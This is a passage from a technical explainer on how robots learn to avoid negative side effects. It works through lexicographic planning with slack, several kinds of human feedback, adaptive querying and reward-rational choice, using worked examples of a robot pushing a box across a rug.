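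The robot then fits a penalty function $R_N(s,a)$ to the reports to predict the penalty in states they don't cover. Saisubramanian and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. In their box-pushing experiments, they trained it on two features: whether the robot was pushing the box, and which of three surfaces it was on. These features have six combinations, while the grid has 225 cells, so a report of harm on one rug cell also applies to the others. This step was easy because the researchers had chosen exactly the features that determined the harm.

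In the last step, the robot plans again with two objectives. The task comes first and avoiding the predicted penalty comes second.

### Ranked objectives and slack

A lexicographic MDP ranks several reward functions by priority and uses lower-priority ones only to break ties. Under a strict ranking, a robot that puts speed first would spare the rug only if another route were equally fast. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) relaxes the ranking by allowing some slack on the higher-priority objectives.

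For side effects, the lexicographic MDP has the usual states, actions and transitions, a task reward $R_1$, a second reward $R_2 = -R_N$, and a slack $\delta \ge 0$. The agent looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ V_2^\pi(s_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_1^*(s_0) - V_1^\pi(s_0) \le \delta.$$

Here $V_i^\pi(s_0)$ is the total of reward $i$ the agent can expect from its starting state $s_0$ under policy $\pi$, and $V_1^*(s_0)$ is the highest expected total of the task reward any policy could achieve.

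Suppose each step costs 1, each rug cell carries a penalty of 5, and the robot can choose among three routes. (Discounting is left out for now.)

| Route | Task cost | Rug cells crossed | Penalty | Smallest slack at which the robot takes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 10 | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| Over one corner | 12 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Around the rug | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

With no slack, the robot has to take the 10-step route. A slack of 2 also allows the 12-step route, which does less harm, and a slack of 4 allows the route that avoids the rug. A slack of 3 gives the same result as a slack of 2, because no route takes 13 steps.

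The user can set the slack, or the robot can calculate the smallest slack that avoids the harm altogether. It first solves the task as usual and gets a cost of 10. It then disables every action that causes a side effect, which removes all pushes over the rug, and solves the task again. The best remaining route has a cost of 14, so the algorithm returns the difference, 4. A smaller slack would not be enough, because every harmless route is still available in the reduced model and none has a lower cost. If disabling the actions leaves no way to finish the task, the algorithm returns infinity, and the user has to choose a slack.

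The algorithm doesn't check whether avoiding the last bit of harm justifies the extra steps. In the example, the first 2 extra steps remove 10 points of penalty and the next 2 remove only 5. If the way around the rug took 40 steps, the algorithm would return a slack of 30, and the robot would walk 28 steps further than on the corner route to avoid a single cell of rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest showing the user plans for a range of slack values.

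### Why not add the penalty to the task cost?

A simpler planner could multiply the penalty by a weight $w$ and add the result to the number of steps. Saisubramanian and colleagues chose a ranking instead, partly because the two quantities may have different units, such as minutes of pushing and the cost of cleaning a rug. A suitable weight is also hard to guess. In the example, the robot goes straight across the rug if $w$ is below 0.2, over its corner if $w$ is between 0.2 and 0.4, and around it if $w$ is above 0.4. Most owners would find it easier to say that they can spare 2 extra steps than to choose $w$.

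Some plans cannot be selected with any weight. If the corner route crossed 2 rug cells instead of 1, its total would be $12 + 10w$, against $10 + 15w$ for the straight route and 14 for the detour. It would beat the straight route only when $w$ is above 0.4 and the detour only when $w$ is below 0.2, so no weight would select it. A slack of 2 would still select it. Wray and colleagues use a case where the order of the objectives differs between states to prove that the best policy of a lexicographic MDP may be one that no weighted sum can single out.

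Saisubramanian and colleagues also compared the two approaches in simulation. Their weighted-sum agent used a penalty of the same form as Krakovna and colleagues' impact penalty, but measured harm with a learned model of the side effects. They tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported results for 0.8, which worked best in training. This agent did poorly no matter how many reports it learned from. With a perfect model of the side effects, it did much better, and sometimes about as well as an agent that knew about the harm from the start.

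One likely reason is that a weighted sum depends on the size of the learned penalty. With a weight of 0.8 and the true penalty of 5 per cell, the robot goes around the rug. If it had learned a penalty of only 1 per cell, the weighted sums for the three routes would be 12.4, 12.8 and 14, and it would choose the lowest, pushing the box straight across. A ranked planner with a slack of 4 would still go around, because it uses the penalty only to identify the least harmful route.

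Ranking is more vulnerable to small penalties predicted by mistake. If the learned model wrongly predicts a penalty of 0.1 for harmless tiles, a ranked planner may use up its whole slack to avoid them, whereas a weighted-sum agent would almost ignore them. The comparison may also have favoured the ranked planner, because its slack came from the algorithm above, which needs to know which actions cause harm. If the researchers gave that algorithm the true list of harmful actions, the ranked planner had information that the weighted-sum agent lacked.

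### A limit on each action

Checking the slack for a whole plan can take a lot of computation, so Wray and colleagues use a rule that considers one action at a time. The planner solves the task first and then keeps only the actions that give up little in any one state:

$$A_2(s) = \Big\{a \in A : \max_{a'} Q_1(s,a') - Q_1(s,a) \le \eta \Big\}, \qquad \eta = (1-\gamma)\,\delta.$$

$Q_1(s,a)$ is the task reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then does the task as well as possible. The planner chooses among the remaining actions to minimise harm.

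This limit keeps the total loss within the slack, because even if the agent loses $\eta$ at every step forever, its discounted losses add up to $\eta(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \eta/(1-\gamma) = \delta$.

But a detour usually loses a lot of reward in one decision. Suppose the three routes start at different doors, and the robot cannot switch routes after going through one. With a slack of 4 and $\gamma = 0.95$, the value used in the experiments, each action may lose at most 0.2. Choosing the door that leads around the rug loses 4 and choosing the door to the corner route loses 2, so the rule excludes both. The robot pushes the box straight across, although the total loss from the detour around the rug is within the slack.

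Discounting the step costs changes these numbers but not the outcome. If a single decision at the start commits the robot to a detour that uses all the slack, that decision loses $\delta$, which is more than $(1-\gamma)\delta$ whenever $\gamma$ is above zero. The rule therefore excludes a detour that the slack algorithm was meant to allow.

Spreading the loss over several decisions may not help either. In the driving simulation, moving slowly costs 2 and moving fast costs 1, so slowing down for a puddle loses 1. A slack of 4 should be enough for four puddles, but if the limit for each decision is 0.2, the car is not allowed to slow down for any of them. It would need a slack of 20 before it could slow down for a puddle.

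Wray and colleagues say that their bound covers the worst case and that users can relax it in practice. But a looser limit can let losses add up. If each action may lose up to 4, a robot that crosses three rooms with a rug in each could take a 4-step detour in every room, for a total loss of 12. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) describes the per-state limit as an approximation to a slack on the whole plan.

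The published results suggest that Saisubramanian and colleagues used a looser limit than the one they state. The slack they computed was typically within 15% of the task's cost. On a 15 × 15 grid with steps that cost 1 or 2, a strict limit based on such a small slack would have ruled out nearly every detour, yet harm decreased as they raised the slack.

### Applying the slack to the whole plan

In *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (2022), Miura, Wray and Zilberstein apply the slack to the expected cost from the starting state. Their planner first finds the lowest task cost, 10 in the rug example, and then looks for the least harmful plan that costs at most $10 + \delta$. A slack of 4 therefore permits the detour whether the robot loses the 4 steps in one decision or in several. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also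 measures the loss over whole policies, for agents that learn by trial and error.

Miura and colleagues prove that a suitable plan that reaches the goal always exists, as long as the goal can be reached and never reaching it has an infinite task cost. A fixed budget doesn't guarantee this. If the owner demanded a route of at most 9 steps, for example, no route would meet the limit.

The best plan may choose between routes at random. With a slack of 3, a robot that always takes the same route has to cross the corner of the rug, for a penalty of 5. If it chose between the corner route and the detour by coin toss on each trip, it would average 13 steps and a penalty of 2.5. Half its trips would take 14 steps, one over the limit, but this is allowed because the limit applies only to the average. An owner who wants predictable behaviour can insist on a fixed route, but finding the best fixed plan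 is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

In tests on racing, rescue and hybrid-car problems, plans based on the per-state limit tended to change abruptly as the limit rose, while plans based on the whole-plan slack usually changed more smoothly. On one race track, the per-state method did not give up any time to improve the other two objectives, although the resulting scores were similar. Miura and colleagues also made whole-plan slack more practical by searching only the relevant part of the state space. On 30 rescue problems with about 88 million states each, the usual linear program solved none within an hour, while the fastest version of their search solved 28, typically after generating a few thousand states.

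### How much slack the experiments needed

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the effect of slack by varying it from 40% to 100% of the computed minimum. The agents had learned from 7,000 queries to a simulated person or from 100 episodes of exploration. Harm tended to fall as slack increased, while the average cost of the task hardly changed. With some types of feedback, more slack made no difference because the agent had not learned enough about the harm to use the extra slack.

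Results in a single room can differ from these averages. In the rug example, 40% of the computed slack is 1.6 steps, which is too few for a new route. At 50%, the robot can take the corner route and avoid two-thirds of the harm. Nothing changes between 50% and just under 100%.

The researchers also tested rooms where every path crossed a surface that the box would damage, but agents could reduce the harm by crossing one that it would damage only mildly. The algorithm returns an infinite slack in such rooms, so the researchers set the slack to 15% of the expected task cost. They chose 15% because most of the values computed for avoidable harm had been below that. The figure comes from two kinds of small grid world and may not suit other environments, since the rug example needs 40%.

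### Living with the first harm

Someone usually has to tolerate the first side effect, so Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict their method to effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, and that don't prevent the robot from finishing its task.

Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein surveyed people on whether they would tolerate such effects. Saisubramanian reports in *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* that the team recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to answer a preliminary questionnaire. The team then invited 300 of these people to take two further surveys and received 183 valid responses to each. One survey was about a robot that sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor, and the other was about a self-driving car that gives passengers a bumpy ride through potholes or brakes sharply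 at stop signs.

Tolerance varied among respondents and depended on how severe the effect was. They were willing to accept mild to moderate effects but wanted the system to reduce them as far as possible. They were also willing to help, and the simplest way was to give feedback. They were generally willing to accept somewhat worse performance, such as a longer route, which is the finding most relevant to slack. They were more positive about this trade-off for the car than for the cleaning robot, perhaps because human drivers also take detours to avoid bad roads.

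The survey supports the use of slack for small annoyances, although people may be less patient with a real wet wall than with a hypothetical one. In all three scenarios, the respondents themselves would suffer the side effect. In the example of the car that splashes pedestrians, however, the passenger chooses the slack and saves time, while the pedestrian gets wet without having been consulted.

Learning from a first harm is also more useful when the same situation will come up again. A robot that learns from dirtying one rug can avoid dirtying the others in the house, perhaps for years. If it breaks the owner's only vase, she has no other vase for it to protect.

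### When the task should not come first

Because the robot ranks the task above the harm, it will do any amount of damage if avoiding that damage would exceed its slack. Suppose the owner sets the slack to 2 and has left a laptop on the one rug cell that the corner route crosses. Crossing other rug cells does less damage, but the straight route also crosses the laptop's cell. The robot pushes the box over the laptop rather than walk 2 more steps, and it would do the same whether the penalty for that cell were 5 or 5,000. Ignoring the size of the penalty protects the robot from some errors in what it has learned, but it also means that even a very large penalty can't override the limit.

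Saisubramanian and colleagues recognise that safety-critical side effects may require the opposite order, in which the agent minimises harm first and pursues the task second. In the rug example, the robot would then take the 14-step detour, because it is the fastest harmless route. In a fully carpeted room, however, the robot would never move the box, because leaving it in place does the least harm.

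The original lexicographic MDP lets the order of objectives depend on the state. Wray and colleagues used this for a car that can drive itself on some roads. When the driver is alert, the planner puts travel time first, with 10 seconds of slack for choosing roads where the car can drive itself. When the driver is tired, it puts reducing fatigue first. A car could similarly put speed first on an empty street and avoiding splashes first near pedestrians. Saisubramanian and colleagues use one order for all states, which is easier to analyse. With several orders, Wray and colleagues need an additional assumption to prove that their algorithm converges.

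The method also assumes that the best task policy in the agent's model is the best one in the real environment. This is plausible for a car that engineers have tested at length. It is false for the reward from the participant in Booth and colleagues' study that kept the player drinking for the whole game. A learned penalty might stop the player from damaging something at the water's edge, but it could not make the player look for food unless the slack were large enough to give up most of the stated reward.

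### Leaving the reward alone or revising it

If an owner complains about a rug, a designer could change the original reward instead of adding a second one. Saisubramanian and colleagues object that operators would probably have to suspend and retest the system after every complaint. They think updating the reward through inverse reward design better suits safety-critical side effects, which are serious enough to justify taking a system out of service.

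Keeping the two rewards separate also guarantees that the robot's expected task performance falls by no more than $\delta$, as long as the task model is correct and the planner enforces the slack properly. Saisubramanian and colleagues compare eight approaches to side effects and credit only their own with a bound of this kind.

But the robot's behaviour can change even when its reward does not. After the complaint about the rug, the robot takes a route it may never have taken in testing, and this route could lead past a vase that nobody has thought to mention. The slack limits only how many steps the robot can lose, so it puts no limit on how many new side effects the robot can cause.

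The guarantee is weaker still when the task reward combines several goals. Suppose a car's reward subtracts 1 for each minute of driving and 100 for each failure to yield to a pedestrian. A slack of 4 is meant to allow a few extra minutes of driving, but it also permits a policy that raises the chance of one failure to yield by 4 percentage points, if that policy splashes fewer people. A lexicographic MDP can have any number of objectives, so the designers could prevent this by making yielding a separate objective, ranked first with no slack, followed by travel time and then splashing. However, they would have to split up the reward they had tested, which is the kind of redesign the method was supposed to avoid.

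A revised reward can also set how bad a side effect is compared with a delay, so a large enough harm can outweigh completing the task. If the robot keeps a posterior over rewards, it can be careful about things that have not gone wrong yet, whereas a robot that has learned only from complaints about rugs has no particular reason to hesitate at lava.

The choice therefore depends on how serious the harm is and how much the existing reward can be trusted. A separate penalty suits a well-tested robot that makes the same small mess every day. If a robot breaks a laptop even once, stopping it and reconsidering what its reward leaves out makes more sense than adding a penalty.

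The two approaches could also share information. An owner who raises the slack from 2 to 4 after seeing the robot cross the corner of her rug has shown that sparing one cell is worth at least 2 extra steps to her. The planner uses her choice only to set a new limit, but an agent that also inferred her true reward could use it as evidence about how much she minds dirt in other rooms.

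## What different kinds of feedback teach the agent

The owner in the rug example reported a penalty of 5 per cell, but few people could give such a number for a dirty rug. It is easier to say no, to correct the robot, or to do the job while it watches. Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several of these kinds of feedback. With each one, the agent has to turn a person's response into a label for an action in a state, and it can easily infer more from the response than the person meant.

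### From responses to labels

Most feedback formats don't give the agent a number, so the agent records 0 for an acceptable action and a fixed penalty for an unacceptable one. The researchers set this penalty to 10, the largest in the problem.

| Format | What the person does | What the agent records | What it may wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact penalty | Gives the penalty for an action the agent picks at random | That number | A rough guess is accurate |
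| Strict approval | Rejects any harmful action the agent asks about | 10 if rejected, 0 if approved | Mild harm is as bad as severe harm |
| Lenient approval | Rejects only severely harmful actions | 10 if rejected, 0 if approved | Mild harm doesn't matter |
| Corrections | Watches the agent work, stops it when it does harm and names a better action | 0 for the named action and 10 for every other action in that state; 0 for anything the person lets pass | Every alternative to the correction is harmful |
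| Demonstrations | Performs the whole task | 10 where the agent's own policy would act differently, 0 where it would do the same | The person acted differently in order to avoid harm |
| Exploration | Nothing, but a designer must put penalties into a simulator | The simulator's penalty | The simulator's penalties are right |

Corrections produce the most false labels. In the driving simulation, the car can move in four directions at two speeds. Suppose it is about to drive fast through a puddle and its owner tells it to go north slowly. The car records a penalty of 10 for each of the other seven actions, although three of them are also slow and would not splash anyone. If its learned model uses only speed, puddles and pedestrians, it predicts a penalty of 7.5 for crossing a puddle slowly, the average of one 0 and three 10s, and 10 for crossing it fast. The car will still prefer to slow down,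 but it may waste its slack driving around puddles it could have crossed harmlessly.

Demonstrations can mislead the agent in a similar way. If the owner carries a box past the left side of a plant and the robot would have passed on the right, the robot records harm on the right, even if she had no reason to prefer the left. The robot uses the demonstration only as a source of labels and doesn't imitate her route.

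### Which formats worked best

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the formats on five box-pushing and five driving problems, all on 15 × 15 grids. Severe side effects carried a penalty of 10 and mild ones a penalty of 5. The agent learned either from a program that stood in for a person and answered up to 7,000 queries, or by exploring for up to 100 episodes. The researchers averaged the harm over 100 trials.

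When the agent could avoid side effects altogether, it needed fewer samples with corrections than with any other type of feedback, because each correction specifies an acceptable action. Exact penalties and strict approval both reduced harm substantially after 500 queries. Lenient approval did worse because the agent never learned about mild harm. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but adding more did not always reduce harm, partly because the person sometimes demonstrated a safe action that would have exceeded the agent's slack. Exploration worked within a reasonable number of episodes, whether the agent chose a random action 10%, 50% or 90% of the time.

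These budgets would be demanding for a real person. At 5 seconds per answer, 500 queries would take about 42 minutes and 7,000 would take almost 10 hours. But the box-pushing agent had only six combinations of features to learn about, so most of its random questions must have asked about something it already knew.

The ranking changed in box-pushing rooms where every route did some damage. For example, one route might cross 4 cells of a mildly vulnerable surface, for a true penalty of 20, while another crosses 3 cells of a severely vulnerable one, for a true penalty of 30. An agent trained with strict approval assigns a penalty of 10 to each cell, so it expects totals of 40 and 30 and takes the more harmful route. An agent trained with lenient approval expects 0 and 30 and takes the less harmful one. But if there were also a harmless detour, this agent would have no reason to prefer it to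 the mildly harmful route.

Strict approval did worse in these rooms, while demonstrations caught up with the other formats. Demonstrations may have improved because demonstrators could only choose the least harmful route, so a difference from the agent's route more often meant that the agent's route was more harmful. The researchers did not repeat this test for driving, because a car can always avoid splashing people by slowing down.

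### Which situations the agent learns about

The formats also differ in where the agent gathers its labels. When Saisubramanian and colleagues mapped this for the driving problems, the labels from exact penalties and approval covered the widest range of states, because the agent picked its questions at random. But people find it hard to judge an isolated action without seeing what the agent is trying to do.

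Corrections come only from states the agent visits under its current policy, and demonstrations only from states the person visits. Exploration covered the fewest states, because even an agent that often acts at random tends to stay near its usual route. This limited coverage was often enough in the experiments, since the states near that route matter most for the task.

Corrections on the route over the rug give the agent no labels for the new route it takes when it plans again. A person can correct it there too, but she has to keep watching. Demonstrations don't need constant supervision, but they give the agent no labels for states the person never entered.

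### Choosing where and how to ask

An agent could combine feedback formats by asking for detailed corrections near a fragile vase and quick approvals elsewhere. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues let the agent choose which states to ask about and which format to use. They add versions of approval and correction in which the person also says whether the harm is mild or severe, and a ranking format in which the person picks the safer of two actions. The agent labels the chosen action harmless and the other severely harmful, so it mislabels at least one action whenever both are safe or both are harmful.

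The agent first groups states with similar features into clusters. After each round of questions, it measures how far the answers in each cluster differed from what it had predicted:

$$IG(k) = \frac{1}{|\Omega_k|}\sum_{s\in\Omega_k}\sum_{l}\hat p_t(l\mid s)\,\log\frac{\hat p_t(l\mid s)}{\hat q_{t-1}(l\mid s)}.$$

$\Omega_k$ is the set of states the agent asked about in cluster $k$, and $l$ is one of three labels: no harm, mild harm or severe harm. For each state, $\hat p_t$ gives the share of actions with each label according to the feedback so far, and $\hat q_{t-1}$ gives the shares the agent predicted beforehand. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The agent asks more questions in clusters with higher scores. If three clusters have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the agent can ask about 10 states, it chooses 6,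 3 and 1 states from them.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent predicted that all four actions in a state were harmless, and the feedback showed that one was severely harmful. The predicted shares were (1, 0, 0) and the observed shares were (0.75, 0, 0.25). The divergence is infinite because the agent gave severe harm a probability of zero. A working program has to avoid this, for instance by giving every label a probability of at least 0.01, which would make the divergence about 0.6.

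The measure also ignores which action has which label. If the agent predicts that turning left is severely harmful and turning right is harmless, when the reverse is true, the shares are identical and the divergence is zero. The agent would conclude that it had nothing more to learn in that state.

The agent then picks the format $f$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f\,C(f)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f+\epsilon}},$$

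where $\psi(f)$ is the probability that the person will answer in that format, $C(f)$ is the cost to her in time or effort, $t$ is the current round, $n_f$ is the number of answers so far in that format, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The paper calls $V_f$ the information gain of the format, but dividing by information gain would favour uninformative questions. The formula makes more sense if we consider how the agent calculates $V_f$. It compares the feedback with its predictions after it has learned from that feedback, so a low $V_f$ means that little disagreement remains.

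For example, suppose the owner answers 90% of approval requests at a cost of 1, with a $V_f$ of 0.5, and 60% of correction requests at a cost of 3, with a $V_f$ of 0.1. The first term is then 1.8 for approval and 2.0 for corrections. The second term encourages the agent to try formats it has rarely used. After 10 rounds with 6 approvals and 3 corrections, adding this term brings the totals to about 2.4 and 2.9, so the agent asks for a correction.

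### Results in four simulated tasks

The researchers tested the method in a city where a robot can damage grass, a room where it can break vases, and a box-pushing task where it can prevent harm by wrapping the box first. An earlier version of *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* also covers Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a road with ten cars. The agent learned Freeway from real people's recorded demonstrations and eye movements, while a program simulated the feedback in the other tasks. In all four tasks, adaptive querying led to about the same amount of harm as the best competing method, or less. The competing methods included always asking in the format that takes the least effort to answer, always asking in the format most likely to get an answer, and choosing at random which states to ask about.

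Avoiding harm usually made the task itself more expensive. The table shows the average cost of completing each task, with a budget of 400 for questions in the first three:

| Task | Agent that ignores side effects | Agent that knows every penalty | Reward inference | Adaptive querying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, harm unavoidable | 36.1 | 51.4 | 40.1 | 64.8 |
| Vases, harm unavoidable | 36.0 | 54.5 | 37.4 | 52.7 |
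| Box pushing, harm avoidable | 39.8 | 44.6 | 42.2 | 48.3 |
| Freeway, harm avoidable | 61,661 | 3,760 | 71,717 | 1,727 |

Reward inference, a rival method, chooses feedback formats based on how rational the person's answers seem. It kept costs low in the first three tasks but caused more harm, especially when some harm was unavoidable.

Anand and colleagues conclude that adaptive querying doesn't substantially affect task performance. But in the city, its task cost was 79% higher than that of ignoring side effects, compared with only 42% higher for an agent that already knew every penalty. The earlier version of the paper reports task costs for adaptive querying of 49.2 in the city and 63.0 with the vases, but the same figures for the other methods. The extra cost therefore seems to depend on the details of the method. Freeway differs because a collision sends the chicken back, so avoiding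 harm also helps it finish sooner.

Tests of fixed combinations showed that the order of formats matters. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in the box-pushing task and after them in the vase room. The better order would be hard to know in advance, which is a good argument for letting the agent choose. The agent can also stop asking questions early, once its predictions agree closely enough with the feedback. In the first three tasks, this rule reduced the number of questions without much increase in harm.

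The researchers also had 30 people, aged 18 to 72, teach a physical robot arm to deliver a plush toy and a rigid box without hitting fragile objects. Participants practised each feedback format and rated how likely they would be to answer a request for it. These ratings set the robot's values of $\psi$. The researchers report that the robot asked for informative feedback that suited its users and helped it learn faster.

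### When to ask

Interrupting someone at the wrong moment is also a problem. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika, 2025) tested a rule that lets a robot ask for help only when its performance falls or stops improving, and requires a pause after each question. In a simulated cube-picking task, a robot that followed this rule succeeded every time and used 13.2% of its question budget. A robot that always asked also succeeded every time but used 26.6%, and one that never asked succeeded 61% of the time.

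However, a robot that asked at random also succeeded every time and used only 12.6% of its budget. Muraleedharan and Anamika attribute this to the task being so simple that help was useful at almost any moment. A progress rule can also miss side effects. A robot that pushes a box straight across a rug is making good progress, so it would have no reason to ask anything.

Asking the most informative question can discourage the person who answers it. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) points out that such a question often compares behaviours the robot considers about equally good, even if both are bad. The user may see no improvement, even as the robot's estimate of her preferences becomes more accurate. The usual measure of informativeness also averages over possible answers, some of which may teach the agent little. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*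 (2025) proposes requesting the feedback whose least helpful possible answer would reduce error the most.

Richer questions can also save time. In the word-classification task of *Beyond Labels* (2026), people took about 6.5 seconds to label a set of four items and select one of them. That response can provide up to 3 bits of information. A yes-or-no answer provides at most 1 bit, so people would have to give one about every 2.2 seconds to match that rate.

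People can also give a robot feedback without being asked. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) aims to compare how much information requested and volunteered feedback provide, and how much human effort each takes. Volunteered feedback has an advantage for side effects, because an owner can notice dirt on her rug even if the robot has no reason to ask about it.

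### Learning from complaints alone

People who volunteer feedback may speak up only when something goes wrong. An agent that trained its penalty model on nothing but complaints would predict harm everywhere, so it must either treat silence as approval or learn from some other source what good behaviour looks like. Poole and Lee (2026), in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, take the second approach. Their agent imitates a mixture of good and poor demonstrations, and its training objective includes an extra term:

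$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\log\tau(s,a)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy the agent is learning, and $\alpha$ sets how much influence the feedback has. When all feedback is negative, $\tau$ is 10 for an action that drew a complaint and 1 for any other. Since $\log 1 = 0$, the term penalises only the probability the policy gives to actions people complained about.

In one experiment, the agent had to reach a goal by an approved path, with hazards on either side that it could not sense. The poor demonstrations wandered around the goal without reaching it, and a person watched replays of them and pressed keys to praise or criticise what happened. These are the results for the strongest imitation method, with 10 good demonstrations and 50 poor ones:

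| Feedback | Central path: reached goal | Central path: steps in hazards | Edge path: reached goal | Edge path: steps in hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 15.0% | 59% | 23.7% |
| Praise and criticism | 95% | 2.0% | 71% | 9.7% |
| Criticism only | 93% | 0.7% | 75% | 13.4% |

Removing the praise made little difference, except that the agent spent somewhat more time in hazards on the edge path. Poole and Lee suspect that criticism is most useful at the point where a demonstration starts to go wrong. In three simulated movement tasks with speed limits, a program criticised violations in the poor demonstrations but praised nothing in them, and misalignment fell by as much as 98%. For a two-legged walker, the researchers also had to mark the good demonstrations as correct, probably because the walker has so many possible actions.

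The agent in these tests learned from good demonstrations as well as complaints. On the edge path, discarding the poor demonstrations worked better than using them. An agent that simply copied the 10 good ones reached the goal 85% of the time and spent 6.8% of its steps in hazards, which is better than any result in the table. On the central path, where the poor demonstrations often passed through the right places, the same method reached the goal only 71% of the time. Results also depended on how many of the poor demonstrations the person commented on. In a version with 50 good demonstrations, results on both paths were slightly worse when she commented on only half of the poor ones, and barely better than with no feedback when she commented on a fifth.

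### Feedback as a choice among alternatives

The methods so far assign a fixed meaning to each response, such as a penalty of 10 for every action the person did not name. In reward-rational choice, which Jeon and colleagues introduced, the agent instead asks how likely the person would have been to respond in this way under each possible reward function:

$$P(c^*\mid r,\mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c^*)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}.$$

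$\mathcal{C}$ is the set of responses the person could have given, and $c^*$ is the one she gave. The function $\psi$ maps each response to a path for the robot or a distribution over paths, and here it is unrelated to the chance of an answer. As in inverse reward design, $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the best option.

An agent can apply this formula to different kinds of evidence once it knows the options and what each one means. When someone nudges a robot's arm, the options are all the nudges they could have given, and each corresponds to a smoothly altered path. When someone switches a robot off, the options are to let it finish or to make it stop where it is. A designer's proxy reward and the condition of a room also count as choices. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses the same scheme for six types of feedback, including numerical ratings and descriptions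 of good or bad features.

In the rug example, the robot can push the box straight across the rug in 10 steps, or go around it on the left or the right in 14. The owner corrects the robot and sends it left. If the robot used fixed labels instead, it would treat the right-hand route as being as harmful as crossing the rug.

Now suppose the robot uses reward-rational choice with $\beta = 1$. It initially assigns probability 0.5 to crossing the rug doing harm equivalent to 15 steps, and 0.1 to the right-hand route doing that much harm. If only crossing the rug does harm, the owner has two equally good detours and would choose the left one half the time. If neither does harm, she would choose it about 2% of the time, because it takes 4 extra steps. After the correction, the probability that crossing the rug is harmful rises to 0.97, while the probability for the right-hand route rises only to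 0.18.

This result depends on the options the robot thinks she had. If a sofa prevented her from pushing the robot to the right, her correction is no evidence about that route, and its probability should stay at 0.1. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the robot usually has to guess the set of options and may guess wrong. The robot also needs to know how each response translates into behaviour. As in inverse reward design, the inference depends on the right $\beta$ and a suitable prior, and the calculation is often intractable, whereas an agent with fixed labels only has to train an ordinary classifier.

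The agent can combine different types of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, as long as the responses are independent given the reward. Unlike a table of penalties, the resulting posterior records how uncertain the agent is. The agent can also calculate which type of feedback to ask for next. In simulated grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were most useful at first and comparisons between two paths were more useful later.

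A person's choice of feedback format can itself be evidence about the intended reward. In another simulation, a person could either correct a robot's path or switch it off, and every available correction led through lava. When the person switched it off, a robot that also considered the rejected corrections became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the switch-off. But when the simulated person chose between the formats at random, a robot that assumed the choice was deliberate learned a much worse reward.

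### Wrong, late and inconsistent feedback

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* assumes that people answer immediately and accurately, but people often don't. Random errors may do little damage. If an owner who gives corrections looks away half the time, the robot records a penalty of 10 for half of its rug crossings and 0 for the rest, so it predicts a penalty of 5 and still prefers the bare floor. The errors matter more if her attention is uneven. If she watches the hall closely but seldom looks into the study, the robot may learn that an antique rug in the study matters less than a doormat in the hall.

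People may also give too much praise. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) reports that people may praise robots more when they look cuter. In the paper's simulated grid world, a standard learning method never scored above −18 when two-thirds of the feedback was positive. If a cute robot treats praise as proof that an action is harmless, it may take longer to learn that it is damaging the furniture.

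An agent can link a late complaint to the wrong action. If a robot crosses a cell every 0.3 seconds and its owner needs 0.6 seconds to react, her complaint about the rug arrives two cells later, perhaps when the robot is already on bare floor. Poole and Lee therefore spread each response over the states from a short period before it. On the edge path, with few good demonstrations, they compared periods of 300, 600 and 1,000 milliseconds. The 1,000-millisecond period gave the highest success rate, 76%, and the 600-millisecond period gave the least time in hazards, 9.7%, but the results varied too much between runs to show that any of the three was best.

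A person may also praise an action one day and criticize it the next. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot according to how its performance compares with what they expected. An owner who has watched her robot drag boxes across the whole rug for a week may praise it for crossing only a corner. With fixed labels, the robot would record that crossing the corner is harmless. Under reward-rational choice, it would infer only that she prefers this to what she had expected, and it would need to know what she had expected to make that inference.

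## When the agent's model cannot describe the side effect

Feedback can look inconsistent even when the owner is consistent. She may object when the robot pushes the box on the rug but accept it on the bare floor. If the robot's penalty model leaves out the floor surface, the robot will record the same action as harmful in the first case and harmless in the second.

### One action with two labels

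Suppose the owner reports a penalty of 5 for each push over the rug, and one in five of the pushes she judges is over the rug. A model whose only feature is whether the robot is pushing will predict the average, a penalty of 1 per push, everywhere in the room. Here is what it predicts for the three routes from the earlier example:

| Route | Pushes | Rug cells crossed | True penalty | Predicted penalty |
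|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 10 | 3 | 15 | 10 |
| Over one corner | 12 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Around the rug | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |

The predictions rank the routes in exactly the wrong order. The robot now associates harm with pushing for longer, so it goes straight across the rug no matter how much slack it has. More reports would only make it more confident in the average.

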